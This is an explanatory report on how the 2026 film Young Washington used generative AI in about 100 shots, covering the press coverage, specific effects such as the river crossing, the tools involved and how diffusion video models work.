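# Young Washington and its use of AI in about 100 shots

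## What is Young Washington, and what was reported about its use of AI?

*Young Washington* is a 2026 American war drama about George Washington's first years as a soldier, two decades before he commanded the army of the American Revolution. Jon Erwin directed it, produced it with three others, and wrote it with Tom Provost and Diederik Hoogstraten. Angel Studios released it in American cinemas on July 3, 2026, the day before the 250th anniversary of American independence. At about that time, Erwin told the trade magazine *Variety* that about 100 of the film's shots used generative AI, software that produces new images from patterns it has learned.

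### The film

The story runs from 1753 to 1755, when Britain and France were fighting over the Ohio Country. The British Army will not give Washington a commission because he is a colonial, so he joins the Virginia militia and carries a message telling the French to leave. He nearly drowns in the icy Allegheny River, fails to stop an attack in which a French officer dies, and surrenders a small outpost called Fort Necessity. In 1755 he rallies the survivors after French and Canadian troops ambush the British general Edward Braddock. William Franklyn-Miller plays Washington, with Ben Kingsley, Andy Serkis, Mary-Louise Parker and Kelsey Grammer in supporting parts. Erwin's description of the film's mix of manners and frontier violence became the title of a promotional Rotten Tomatoes interview, *It's Like Pride and Prejudice Meets The Revenant*. Washington had never been the subject of a major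 film, according to the Washington Examiner's *At last, a George Washington movie* (2026).

Erwin founded Wonder Project, the main production company, and runs its creative side. Realscreen Summit's *Speaker Jon Erwin*, his speaker's biography for a television industry conference, describes the company's market as "the faith and values audience" and credits him with the biblical series *House of David*. Angel Studios, the distributor, serves much the same audience and is known for *Sound of Freedom* and *The Chosen*. It also relies on that audience to fill seats. In *Angel’s George Washington Movie Is Boring*, Gottesman described Grammer appearing partway through the credits to ask viewers to pay for someone else's ticket. Advance sales were strong. Angel's chief executive, Harmon, said in Movieguide's *Angel CEO Hopes Audiences Are ‘Moved by the Experience’ of New Movie* that the company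 had sold 109,000 tickets about a month before the opening. That was roughly a week before the first complaint about AI that the press later reported.

Angel announced the film in July 2025, and shooting began in Ireland in late August. The $20 million budget was small for a period film with three battles. The American film industry's ratings board had rated it PG-13 for war violence by April 29, 2026, according to *Young Washington (2026)*, the film's entry in the box-office database The Numbers. Most of the AI work was probably done in the eight months between the start of shooting and the rating. The Numbers classes the July opening, in about 2,700 cinemas, as a wide release.

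### Shots, effects and generative AI

Erwin gave his figure in shots. A shot is a continuous run of images between two cuts, a much smaller unit than a scene. A conversation between two people may take twenty shots, because every cut from one face to the other starts a new one. A feature film usually has well over a thousand shots.

Post-production is the work done after filming, including editing, sound, colour and visual effects. Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists create or alter at this stage, for instance by adding a mountain range behind a field or painting out a telephone pole. Artists have long done this with digital models, digital painting and layers of separately filmed material. Here, "conventional VFX" means effects made with such methods and without generative AI.

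The reports about *Young Washington* concern generative AI, which covers models that produce new images, video, sound or text from patterns learned in training data. An artist can describe a frozen river, or supply footage for the model to change, and get back a picture without anyone building it piece by piece. Filmmakers used other kinds of AI first. Film Stories' *20 films that have used Artificial Intelligence, and how* distinguishes between the kinds used in two Marvel productions. The opening titles of the series *Secret Invasion* came from generative AI in 2023, whereas the film *Shang-Chi* had used a different form of AI in several shots two years earlier.

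An AI-augmented shot is one in which generative AI made or changed some part of the picture, from a bit of forest on the horizon to the entire frame. In one of Erwin's examples, real actors sit on a real raft and AI supplies most of the river. In another, AI turned two employees in street clothes into British soldiers. The total counts all such shots equally, however much AI contributed.

### How the AI use came to light

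On June 11, 2026, Alexander S. Burns, who describes himself as a historian of the Continental Army, Washington's army in the Revolution, posted on X about early clips of the Fort Necessity battle. He was "pretty sure" that the filmmakers were using AI, based on the look of the French soldiers, the lighting and the movement. *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* (Tan, 2026) credited him with first picking out the suspect scenes. His was an informed guess based only on the clips, and his field is eighteenth-century armies rather than AI-generated video.

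Two days later, on June 13, the film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York. (There is some confusion about this date. Gordoni (2026), in *YOUNG WASHINGTON Snags No. 2 July 4th Movie Spot, Director Begins Sequel*, ran a photograph from Nashville with a caption that calls a June 23 event there the "World Premiere", but Tribeca had shown the film ten days before.)

Firmer evidence came on June 23, from the film's own credits. AMC, a large American cinema chain, had included *Young Washington* in its Screen Unseen programme, in which people buy a ticket without knowing what they will see. One viewer, who posts on X as NationOfEagles, thought some moments looked AI-generated and stayed through the credits to check. The picture he posted showed an AI producer and several AI artists among the crew. Tan called it an "alleged" screenshot, which was reasonable at the time because a picture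 of credits is easy to fake. Gottesman later confirmed the job titles by watching the credits at an ordinary showing in Manhattan about three weeks after the release, although his count of the artists differs by one from Tan's.

So the production had acknowledged its use of AI in the credits before Erwin discussed it with Variety. The written part of the Rotten Tomatoes interview, also from June 23, covers the casting of the lead, the battle scenes and the character of the Founding Fathers, with no mention of AI. But Erwin was open about his interest in AI. He is also chief executive of Innovative Dreams, a company that works on AI production, and in that role he had given a keynote on how AI could cut the time and cost of filming. TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up* covered the keynote.

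On June 26, a week before the film opened, Tan gathered the posts and two critical reviews into an article for the entertainment site ComingSoon. He still treated the use of AI as an accusation by viewers, writing "reportedly" in the headline and "allegedly" in the text.

Erwin then confirmed it to Variety. The interview was out by July 3, the film's opening day, when ComingSoon and the Polish games and pop-culture site gram.pl reported on it. It was probably out by July 2, the date in the web address of an article about the film and its AI shots on the film blog World of Reel. Erwin also discussed AI and the film in a separate interview with the film publication IndieWire. By then, the argument had shifted from whether he had used generative AI to how much he had used and whether he should have.

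### "About 100" or "over 100"

The two July 3 reports of the same interview differ slightly on the number of shots. D'Silva (2026), in *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director*, wrote for ComingSoon that, according to Erwin, AI had enhanced about 100 shots. Piwoński (2026), in *AI coraz śmielej wkracza do Hollywood* ("AI is entering Hollywood ever more boldly"), wrote "ponad 100" (over 100) in both the headline and the text. Since both writers were reporting the same interview, the difference most likely arose in the retelling.

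World of Reel very likely wrote "roughly 100", and gram.pl changed it to "over", through loose paraphrase or to make a better headline. Piwoński's gram.pl article gives the World of Reel piece as its source, and that piece's address contains the words "roughly 100 shots were augmented with AI". Blogs usually form such addresses from the headline. Piwoński mentions the Variety interview, but the only source he lists is the blog, which would put him two steps away from Erwin. D'Silva links to the interview directly.

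Her article also contains an apparent error: it says Erwin had employed "five AI articles", presumably meaning artists. But her figure of "about 100" is still the better one, because it matches the World of Reel wording and is more cautious than "over 100", which would be false if there were 96 shots.

The difference between "about 100" and "over 100" shots is small, but it matters here because "over 100" makes the number sound like a threshold the film had crossed, and it accompanied a bigger claim. Piwoński used the higher figure in an article suggesting that the film may be one of the first wide releases in which AI played so large a part.

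The figure in both the D'Silva and World of Reel articles rests on Erwin's word, so their agreement is evidence only of what he said. Neither D'Silva nor Piwoński cites a shot list, a breakdown from an effects company or another member of the crew. As the director, Erwin was in a position to know the number. Effects companies commonly price and track their work shot by shot, so an exact number probably exists in the production's files. The round figure suggests that Erwin was estimating or rounding.

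He also had conflicting reasons to care how the number sounded. He heads an AI production company, so he benefits if the film shows the tools working at scale. But some people were urging others not to see the film, and as its director he also benefits if its use of AI seems limited. The figure is therefore an interested party's estimate, though neither report gives any sign that he adjusted it to suit himself.

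If the figure of 100 is accurate, the AI-augmented shots would make up less than a tenth of the film, assuming it has the usual total of well over a thousand. The Numbers gives a running time of 111 minutes, so at average length these shots would fill less than about 11 minutes. They may well be longer or shorter than average, because wide landscape views tend to stay on screen longer than shots in the middle of a battle, and the film has plenty of both.

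The roughly 100 shots might be spread across the whole film or concentrated in a few scenes. An invented background must be added to every shot that faces it, so a single river crossing could account for a dozen shots or more.

The count of about 100 AI shots doesn't include conventional VFX. According to D'Silva, Erwin told Variety that he had also used conventional VFX and that some viewers had confused it with AI. Computers could therefore have altered far more than 100 shots without contradicting his count.

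## What did AI do in the film's shots?

Erwin gave Variety several examples of AI-augmented shots, including a cannon blast and most of a river. Other writers retold them in varying detail, so the evidence is much better for some uses than for others. It is best for the icy river crossing, which Erwin described in his own words.

### The river crossing

In December 1753 Washington and his guide, Christopher Gist, tried to cross the Allegheny River on a makeshift raft. In the film they fall off it, and Gist pulls Washington out of the freezing water. D'Silva reported that, to shoot the scene, the crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland and put prop ice in it. The actors performed on a real raft in real water, though Erwin said "the water wasn't cold".

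AI then supplied the rest of the river. Erwin said the crew had only a very small area to film in and "just mapped it to a much larger area". According to Piwoński, AI turned the pool into a broad, icebound river while preserving everything the actors had done. (Film Stories has the characters crossing a frozen lake, but it is clearly describing the same scene.)

AI's share of the picture probably varied a lot within this scene. The real Allegheny is several hundred feet wide near the site of the crossing, so the pool could supply only a small part of the water in a wide view. In a close view of a man clinging to the raft, the pool and the prop ice might fill the frame, and AI might have added little or nothing.

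Erwin gave three reasons for working this way: it was safer, it was more affordable, and the production did not have to leave Ireland. D'Silva adds that it spared both the actors and any stunt doubles a dangerous scene. But the safety came from filming in a pool, which crews did long before generative AI existed. In the 1990s, James Cameron shot much of the sinking in *Titanic* in a tank and added the ocean with conventional VFX. Erwin could also have kept his actors just as warm, and stayed in Ireland, by having artists build the river with conventional VFX. AI's main advantage over that method was its lower price. Erwin came close to saying so when he spoke of what was affordable for "a project like this". On a $20 million budget, the realistic alternative to AI may have been a smaller scene.

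### Two employees as British soldiers

D'Silva reported that in the shot of the two employees, AI replaced their street clothes with period uniforms. Piwoński, apparently describing the same shot, says that the soldiers were on horseback and that AI changed their surroundings as well as their clothes.

D'Silva does not mention horses, and neither writer says whether the employees were riding when Erwin filmed them. AI had to change the two men's clothes and replace the background either way, but if they were on foot, it also had to generate two horses and make the men move like riders, which is a much bigger change. The evidence for the horses is also weaker than the evidence for the uniforms, because Piwoński relied on a film blog's account of the interview.

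Neither report gives a reason for using AI in this shot. Piwoński says more generally that AI kept the budget reasonable and allowed scenes that would otherwise have been far more expensive or even impossible to film. Two soldiers on horseback could have been filmed, and the production presumably had some red coats for its three battles. Cost could still explain the choice, though this is a guess. Bringing back horses, handlers and costumes for one shot is expensive, especially if the filmmakers only discover during editing that they need it.

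The soldier shot fits poorly with Erwin's own rule for using AI. He told Variety that filmmakers should do everything they can for real and then use the tools to "amplify your vision". He thinks they work less well when they "replace fundamental aspects of filmmaking". In the soldier shot, AI replaced the costumes and the location, which most filmmakers would call fundamental. The river crossing does fit the rule, because the actors, raft and water were all real.

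### Cannons, sets and landscapes

The battle scenes used prop cannons that did not fire, and AI added the blasts. Film Stories and a review on the blog 100 Catholic Movies both list cannon fire among the film's uses of AI. The reviewer thought the AI was obvious, but looked for confirmation afterwards and cites the Variety interview, so the review is probably not independent evidence about the cannons.

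No one reported a specific reason for using AI here. Safety and cost are plausible reasons, because a live black-powder charge needs trained handlers and a clear space around the gun. But as with the river, conventional VFX could have achieved the same thing. Effects artists have long added flashes and smoke to guns by compositing, or combining several picture elements into one frame. For example, they can lay a separately filmed puff of smoke over the mouth of a prop cannon. So AI may have replaced a routine effects job in these shots without changing what happened on the set.

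The filmmakers also used AI to enlarge or alter the places where Erwin filmed. Ireland stood in for Virginia and the Ohio Country, and a camera pointed in the wrong direction could easily have captured something modern or the edge of a set. Piwoński says the AI artists extended landscapes, added period scenery, and changed a scene's surroundings after filming had finished. Extending a landscape, known as set extension, adds scenery beyond what the crew built or filmed, while changing the surroundings replaces something the camera recorded. The general justification was again cost, along with Erwin's wish for "a bigger canvas".

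The 100 Catholic Movies review also mentions establishing shots, which are usually wide and show the audience where the next scene takes place, such as a fort seen from a distance. They often contain no actors, so a filmmaker could have AI generate the whole picture without losing a performance. This may have happened in *Young Washington*, but the evidence is thin. The reviewer does not say whether AI made these shots from nothing or extended real footage, and D'Silva refers to "AI-generated shots" in her sentence about the film's tools without describing any. Quite possibly, all of the roughly 100 shots began with something a camera had filmed.

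### How much of the picture AI made

The uses differ most in how much of the finished picture came from the camera.

| AI's contribution | Reported example | What the camera recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A detail added | Cannon fire | The battle and a cannon that does not fire |
| Surroundings extended | The river, landscapes and sets | The actors and the part of the setting nearest to them |
| A person's clothing and setting replaced | The British soldiers | Two employees in street clothes |
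| A whole frame generated | Possibly some establishing shots | Nothing |

These categories overlap. A battle shot could have both AI cannon fire and an AI hillside, and the river shots could have both extra ice and extra water. Piwoński's changed surroundings, which left the actors as they were but replaced the place around them, fall somewhere between the second and third rows.

Erwin's total of about 100 shots doesn't reflect any of this. A cannon flash that covers a tenth of the frame for half a second would count the same as a generated view of a valley that fills the frame for five seconds, even though the valley puts 100 times as much AI imagery on the screen. A film with 100 such valleys would have more than eight minutes of generated footage, while one with 100 such flashes would have very little.

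The kind of change matters too, along with how much of the frame it covers and how long it is on screen. Many viewers would probably consider changing the clothes of two distant soldiers a bigger step than adding a stretch of forest, even though the soldiers might cover less of the frame.

Only Piwoński gives any indication of how the shots divide among these uses. He says that AI served above all to expand scenes and visual effects, which suggests that extending surroundings was the most common use and that the soldier shot was unusual. However, he gives no numbers, and the phrase "above all" may be his own or the blog's.

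Even the smallest of these uses ended up in the finished film. Piwoński contrasts *Young Washington* with Martin Scorsese's recent comments about using AI for storyboards, the drawings that filmmakers use to plan shots and that audiences never see. The industry calls an image good enough for the finished film "final pixel", a term Erwin used when Luma, an AI company, announced the launch of Innovative Dreams.

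### The tools and the crew

According to D'Silva, Erwin used three tools: Luma, Amazon's Project Nara and Magnific. She does not match any of them to a particular shot.

Luma makes models that generate and alter video. It also works with Innovative Dreams, the company Erwin runs, so he was using a business partner's product on his own film.

Project Nara is Amazon MGM Studios' AI production platform. TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund* describes it as a platform for "cinematic storytelling" that runs on Amazon's cloud-computing service. According to The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform*, it connects models from Amazon and other companies to software that effects artists already use, such as the 3D program Blender and Adobe's products. Because the platform uses many models, knowing that a shot went through Project Nara would not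 identify which one made the picture.

The platform's use here is a little surprising because The Decoder calls it exclusive, and Angel, not Amazon, released *Young Washington*. Erwin's company, Wonder Project, most likely had access because it makes other productions with Amazon MGM Studios.

Magnific is best known for enlarging pictures and generating fine detail they lack. An artist might use it to sharpen an AI-generated landscape for a cinema screen, but D'Silva does not say how the filmmakers used it.

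Accounts of the AI crew differ slightly, though both total six people. Reports of the Variety interview mention five AI artists, and D'Silva adds an AI producer. The photograph of the credits that Tan described shows one AI producer, four AI artists and one person credited with "AI Utility". That is not an established job title, but in other film departments a utility is a general assistant. On a sound crew, a utility may run cables and help with microphones.

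If the small team of artists shared the work equally, each handled 20 to 25 shots, probably in no more than about eight months. These figures are a poor measure of how hard the work was, because a cannon flash may take an artist far less time than a river.

### Conventional VFX and the missing details

Neither D'Silva nor Piwoński reports which shots Erwin left to conventional VFX, or how many. Erwin gave examples of his use of AI, not a full list, so AI may also have been used for other things in the film that look artificial.

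Some shots probably combined AI with conventional effects work. After AI generates a wider river, for example, an artist may still need to fit it around the actors, match its colour to the next shot and paint out the side of the pool. Effects artists did all of these jobs before generative AI. Such a shot would count towards Erwin's total even if most of the hours went to conventional work.

Apart from the few examples above, there is no public list of which shots used AI, how long each one lasts or which tool made it. The river crossing is the only scene where published accounts describe fairly fully what the crew filmed and what AI added, and even there the number of shots is unknown. Before-and-after footage of all 100 or so shots would answer most of these questions. Film Stories includes a clip of what it calls Erwin's "hybrid filmmaking" approach, but it covers only selected work and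 can't show how AI was used in the rest.

Angel's *Young Washington FAQ*, the distributor's guide for ticket buyers, does not mention AI. It covers other details, such as the amount of swearing (six instances, all mild) and the caption languages.

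## How do generative tools turn filmed footage into a finished shot?

AI-augmented shots usually rely on a diffusion model, which produces a picture or video by removing noise in steps. An artist gives the model filmed footage and a written instruction, then refines the result to cinema quality. Technical papers and the toolmakers' manuals describe this general method, and the crew of *Young Washington* may have used all or only part of it.

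### Compressing the footage

A computer stores video as numbers. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. At 24 frames a second, the normal speed in cinema, a five-second shot has 120 frames. In 1080p (1920 by 1080 pixels), those frames contain about 249 million pixels in total. Working on all of them directly would take far too much computing, so the system compresses the video first.

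It does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network with two halves. The encoder compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent representation, and the decoder turns that grid back into frames. Engineers train both halves together until the decoded video closely matches the original. *RealGeneral* (2025) builds on the video model CogVideoX1.5, whose encoder shrinks width and height by a factor of 8 each and time by a factor of 4. The table applies those factors to the five-second shot and to the same shot in 4K, which has twice the width and height.

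| Version of the shot | Width × height | Frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1080p footage | 1920 × 1080 | 120 | About 249 million pixels |
| 1080p, compressed | 240 × 135 | 30 | 972,000 positions |
| 4K footage | 3840 × 2160 | 120 | About 995 million pixels |
| 4K, compressed | 480 × 270 | 30 | 3,888,000 positions |

These factors are examples, and other models use different ones. The model in the *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) compresses by 16 in each spatial direction and by 8 in time, which would leave an eighth as many positions. The data also shrinks less than the table suggests, because many encoders store 16 numbers at each position, whereas a pixel has three. With 16 numbers per position, the 1080p shot goes from about 746 million numbers to about 15.6 million, which is 48 times fewer, while the number of positions falls by a factor of 256.

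Compression in time came later than compression in space. Many earlier video models borrowed their encoders from image generators and handled frames one by one. To save computing, they also skipped frames at regular intervals, which ignored motion and made the result less smooth, according to the *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025). *Open-Sora* (2024), a freely available video generator, added a second network that compresses by 4 in time, because neighbouring frames were still very similar after frame-by-frame compression. The model then no longer had to skip frames.

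Some detail is permanently lost when video is compressed and decoded. The Open-Sora team tested how closely decoded video matched the original and got a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30.6 decibels, which is a typical error of roughly 3% of the full brightness range. This error is present before the model has generated anything. It hardly matters for a hillside, but it could soften the small movements around an actor's eyes. The network in *Interspatial Attention for Efficient 4D Human Video Generation* (2025) had particular trouble with fast limb movements, which are common in battle scenes. Stronger compression speeds up generation but makes such losses harder to avoid, and *H3AE* (2025) treats the best balance between speed and detail as an open question.

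### Removing the noise

Engineers train the model by damaging compressed videos and having it estimate the damage. Step-Video-T2V uses a version of this called flow matching. Suppose one number in a compressed video is 0.8 and the random noise for that position is −0.4. An equal mixture of the two is 0.2. The model receives such a mixture for every position, along with the share of noise and a description of the video, and must estimate the difference between the clean number and the noise, which here is 1.2. The engineers measure the error, adjust the model slightly to reduce it, and repeat the process over a huge collection of videos.

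To generate a new video, the model starts from pure noise and moves toward a clean video in small steps. If it estimates a difference of 1.2 at some position and the process has 50 steps, it adds a fiftieth of that, 0.024, then estimates again. A single jump would usually produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with a vast number of videos and the first estimate is roughly their average. The early steps mostly settle the layout of the picture, and the later ones the fine detail. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latent representation into frames.

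The written instruction affects every step. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the words into numbers. CogVideoX then joins these to the numbers for the video in one long sequence, as *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) explains. The model uses attention, a calculation of how much each part of the sequence should influence every other part, to relate the word "ice" to particular parts of the picture.

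Attention also helps with temporal consistency, which means keeping objects, faces and light stable from one frame to the next. When attention covers the whole clip, the model can use a coat sleeve in the first second to generate the same sleeve in the last. But this takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs of positions to compare grows with the square of the number of positions. Going from 1080p to 4K means four times as many positions and sixteen times as many pairs, which is a strong reason to generate a shot at a lower resolution and enlarge it afterwards.

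### Steering the model with footage

Text alone is a poor way to direct a shot, because a prompt such as "a river full of ice" doesn't specify where the raft is, how the camera moves or which way an actor turns his head. Recent models therefore accept other inputs too. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) lists reference images, video clips, movement paths and layouts among them.

The simplest of these controls is a mask, a black-and-white image for each frame that marks which areas the model may change. For a scene like the Allegheny crossing, an artist could protect the actors and the raft and let the model change the edges of the pool. Even protected areas can lose detail in the VAE, so the artist would normally restore the original pixels afterwards.

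Other controls carry over one property of the footage and drop the rest. In a depth map, each pixel's brightness shows how far that point is from the camera, so the model can turn a field into a frozen marsh and keep every tree in place. A pose signal reduces each person to a moving stick figure. It preserves a walk or a gesture but not clothing, so the model can put a long military coat on someone who wore jeans. A reference image can show the model which coat to use. Software can estimate both depth and pose from ordinary footage, so the crew does not need special cameras.

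An artist can also edit the first frame as a still picture, get it approved, and have the model carry the change through the clip. Choosing a last frame gives the model an end point as well. Luma added this control to its video-to-video tool in December 2025. Luma AI's *Introducing Ray3 Modify* (2025) advises users to make anything they want to change visible in the first or last frame. *Ray3 Modify User Guide* (Barona, 2025) says the tool accepts clips of up to ten seconds, but its "end frame" is always the one at five seconds. The last three seconds of an eight-second shot would therefore have no fixed frame to guide the model.

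### Keeping the performance or changing the picture

Video-to-video generation changes the appearance of filmed footage while keeping chosen features, such as movement. One common method adds only some noise to the compressed footage, then removes it under a new instruction. With 20% noise, the number 0.8 from the earlier example becomes 0.56, which is still close to what the camera recorded. With 90% noise, it becomes −0.28, and very little of the footage is left. Adding more noise therefore lets the model change more of the shot but preserves less of the actor's performance.

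Luma's users set how closely the result follows the footage with a slider that runs from "Adhere" to "Reimagine". Barona recommends the Adhere end for new textures, colours or lighting, because the result stays close to the original edges and details. Towards Reimagine, the system blurs edges and shapes, which lets a performer drive a creature with a very different body. At the highest settings, it can also infer a camera movement from the performer's pose and add a zoom that nobody filmed.

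Changing a costume, as in the shot that turned two employees into British soldiers, is difficult because the model has to replace the clothes but keep the hands and face. If it follows the footage too closely, the new coat may keep the outline of a modern jacket, and if it follows too loosely, the hands and face may change as well. Errors are harder to see when the soldiers are far from the camera, because the audience can't make out the expression of a figure 40 pixels tall.

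For close shots of a leading actor, the safest method is to generate only the surroundings and lay the filmed actor over them. The lighting may not match, though. If the actor was filmed under a grey Irish sky and the new background shows a sunset, someone still has to relight him or choose a different background.

### Choosing, repairing and enlarging

Each run starts from different random noise, so the same footage and instruction can give many different results. Artists generate several versions and throw most of them away. Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, reported that Kévin Mendiboure's short *Catacombs* took 3,229 generations and 242 hours. A short film rarely has more than a few hundred shots, so most of those generations probably never reached the screen. Mendiboure relied much more on generation than Erwin did, so his numbers are a poor guide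 to how many versions a shot needs when AI only extends a landscape.

Luma's Ray3 model can reduce the waste from rejected versions by producing quick drafts, then turning a chosen one into a high-quality version in a second pass (The Decoder, *Luma AI unveils Ray3, a generative video model with HDR support*).

Even the best version may have a flickering branch or a warped hand. An artist can paint out the fault frame by frame, cover it with another element or use a mask to regenerate only that area. An upscaler, which is software that enlarges video, can also repair some faults, depending on how much it is allowed to change the picture. Magnific's guide to its video upscaler describes two modes. Precision mode enhances what is already in the picture, including mistakes, which may become more visible at higher resolution. Creative mode invents new texture, so it can replace a distorted face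 with a more coherent one.

That freedom is both useful and risky in a historical film. A mode that invents details to sharpen a blurred soldier may also give his uniform the wrong buttons. Magnific recommends Precision for real footage, usually suggests trying Creative first for AI-generated clips, and advises upscaling the two kinds separately. When a shot combines them, it would make sense to upscale the generated background by itself before adding the filmed actor.

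How much a shot must be enlarged depends on the film's final resolution. Digital cinemas show films in 2K, up to 2048 by 1080 pixels, or in 4K, up to 4096 by 2160. A 1080p clip is only slightly too narrow for 2K, but each of its frames has about a quarter of the pixels of a 4K frame, so the upscaler has to fill in the rest.

### Colour, compositing and grain

Colour depth, the number of bits a file uses for each colour value, can be a bigger obstacle than resolution. An 8-bit file has 256 levels each of red, green and blue, while a standard digital cinema file, with 12 bits, has 4,096. A misty sky whose brightness varies by only a tenth of the full range has about 26 levels in 8 bits and about 410 in 12. On a large screen, 26 levels can show up as bands, especially after someone increases the contrast.

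Most generative models produce 8-bit clips made for ordinary screens, according to Barona in *HDR, EXR & Color Spaces*. These clips hold a limited range of brightness and often store all very bright areas as plain white. If a colourist, who adjusts a film's colour and brightness, darkens sunlight on ice in such a clip, the glare turns into a flat grey patch. Footage from a professional camera would still have detail there.

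Luma offers a version of its model that writes 16-bit files in OpenEXR, a format that effects artists already use, with colours in the film industry's ACES standard. *Ray3 brings 16-bit HDR generative video*, a trade article from fxguide, considered the older 8-bit output good enough for experiments and social media but not for film effects work. A 16-bit file gives a colourist more room to adjust the image, though the model still invents the extra detail in the highlights.

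The next step is compositing. To widen a river, an artist cuts the actors and the raft out of the original footage, places them over the generated water and softens the edges where they meet. Wet hair and spray are hard to cut out cleanly, and spray is also partly transparent and moves in every frame. The artist also has to match the new background exactly to the original camera movement, or the actors will seem to slide across it.

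The darkest and brightest parts of both elements then have to match, along with the colour of the light. A shot that looks right by itself can still look out of place after one filmed an hour later under thicker cloud. Only people working on the whole scene can catch this, because the model processed the clip without the shots around it.

Camera images contain grain, a fine random variation, while generated images are often too smooth. A smooth mountain behind a grainy actor is easy to spot as fake, so near the end of the process artists add matching grain to the generated parts or to the whole shot. Magnific's upscaler has a control for adding grain.

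### Typical failures and their remedies

Drift is the gradual or random change of something that should stay the same, such as a face, the number of buttons on a coat or the position of a hill. It happens within clips and even more between them, because each generation starts from new noise. Artists limit it by using short clips, giving the model the same reference images and fixing more frames. A shot that moves past a cabin and back is a hard test, because the cabin has to look the same when it reappears.

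Amazon MGM Studios ran into drift on *Flicker*, a short film about a woman who switches on the desk lamps in a library. Its creative team, FuzzyPixel, started as usual with a script, concept art, storyboards and 3D sets, and made 3D models of the characters and props by hand. According to Amazon, the team planned to train AI models further on its own artwork, guide them with the 3D material and get finished pictures very quickly. But the director, Cris Fudge, found that "there was always random drift in the AI output", and his team spent more and more time fixing mistakes by hand.

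Seungbae Bang, a scientist at the studio, then worked on the problem in his own time. Animators pose a 3D character with a rig, a digital skeleton with handles for moving each part. Bang built a method that matched the rig's positions to the AI's output, which gave the team much more precise control over the poses. Fudge said it "significantly reduced" the drift, so some presumably remained. Amazon gives no figures for the errors or the hours of cleaning. It sells AI production tools, so it has a reason to promote them but little reason to exaggerate how badly they worked at first.

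*Flicker* is good evidence that more reference material doesn't always prevent drift. The team gave the models detailed 3D guides from the start, and the output still drifted. It is weaker evidence for live action, where the filmed actor can go straight into the finished frame and only the surroundings have to be stable.

Generative tools can also get physics wrong, because a diffusion model learns what moving water usually looks like without calculating its weight or pressure. It can produce a convincing river in which a block of ice passes through a log, or waves move as if the raft weren't there. Filming real contact between people and objects avoids the worst of these errors, as the filmmakers did in the pool in Ireland for the river crossing. When filming is impossible, artists can simulate the movement in conventional 3D software and use the result to guide the model.

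Period errors arise because training data mixes images from different centuries. A model asked for an eighteenth-century soldier may blend paintings, other films and photographs of modern re-enactors. Tan listed a left-handed musket and a percussion cap, a nineteenth-century firing device, among the details Burns had flagged in the early clips. AI may not have caused either error, because a props department can hand out the wrong gun and an editor can flip a shot from left to right. Filmmakers can address mistakes that do come from AI by supplying reference pictures of the correct objects and having a historian check the result. That check should come after upscaling, which can introduce its own errors.

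### What Luma, Magnific and Project Nara do

Of Erwin's three tools, Luma most clearly generates imagery. Luma lists swapping wardrobe, swapping environments and relighting among the uses for Ray3 Modify, its video-to-video tool. These uses closely match the soldiers and landscapes in *Young Washington*. Luma also offers Luma Agents, which plan and carry out longer creative jobs across text, images, video and sound, according to Luma AI's *Wonder Project and Luma Launch Innovative Dreams* (2026).

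The release dates narrow down which versions the crew could have used. Luma AI (2025) launched Ray3 on September 18, about three weeks after shooting began, and added Modify in December. Ray3.14 followed in January 2026. Post Magazine's *Luma AI's Ray3.14 reduces generative video tradeoffs* (2026) covers this version, which generates 1080p directly and aims to reduce flicker and drift. All of these came out before the film received its rating in April.

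Ray3.2 almost certainly came too late for *Young Washington*. Luma AI's *Luma Introduces Ray3.2 Model & API* (2026) is dated June 9, four days before the premiere. This version lets an artist fix up to 16 frames in a clip, tracks the expressions of up to eight faces and generates 20 seconds of video at a time. Those features would have suited a crowded battle scene, but Erwin's artists could not have used them unless Luma gave its business partner early access.

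Magnific's role is less clear because the name now covers two things. It originally belonged to an upscaling service, which still exists. The design platform Freepik has since taken the name and now advertises more than 40 AI models, tools for generating and editing images and video, and a shared workspace for teams. D'Silva does not say which one Erwin meant, but the upscaler is more likely, since Erwin already had Luma for generating video. Freepik's *Video Upscaler* gives a limit of 15 seconds per clip, which is long enough for most shots in a feature film.

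Amazon's page on *Flicker* describes a shared workspace where a team can generate material, edit it, comment on it and track its progress. The page doesn't name it, but it is almost certainly Project Nara. The workspace connects to other programs, including Nuke, which artists use for compositing. An artist could therefore generate a background and fit it around an actor without moving files between unrelated systems.

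Blex Media's *Amazon MGM Studios Launches GenAI Creators Fund* reports that Amazon trained some of Nara's models on its own films and series, and that the platform records where material came from to help protect intellectual property. If Erwin's team used that feature, Amazon's system may hold a detailed history of some shots that the public accounts lack.

Amazon announced Nara in May 2026, after the ratings board had rated *Young Washington*, so the crew probably used it before its public launch. Innovative Dreams may have helped Erwin get early access. In a statement carried by TV Technology, Amazon's cloud division listed its work with his company among its investments in AI filmmaking.

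## Where had the film's makers used these methods before?

Erwin had been using generative AI in finished shots for more than a year before *Young Washington* opened, starting with his biblical series *House of David*. While finishing the film, he shot a miniseries, *The Old Stories: Moses*, in front of AI-generated backgrounds and launched a company that sells these methods.

### House of David

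*House of David* follows the biblical David from shepherd to king. Wonder Project makes the series with Amazon MGM Studios for Prime Video. Erwin recalled in the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* that when he pitched it, someone told him to "come up with a smaller idea".

Erwin told Runway, an AI video company, that his production designer had introduced him to AI. Runway published the interview to promote its tools. The designer's results impressed Erwin, so he began experimenting himself. He first used AI for previsualisation, rough images that show a crew what a shot should look like. He then decided that some of this work was good enough to enlarge and use in the show.

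The main result of these methods in the first season was a sequence in episode six about the origin of the giant Goliath. The crew filmed actors against green screens, and AI generated a dark sky, rain, mountains and winged angels. Erwin said this took "a couple weeks", compared with four or five months by conventional methods. The longer time is his estimate, since nobody made the sequence both ways. It is plausible because rain, smoke and feathers all take effects artists a long time, but that also makes it a poor guide to how much time AI would save on a simpler shot.

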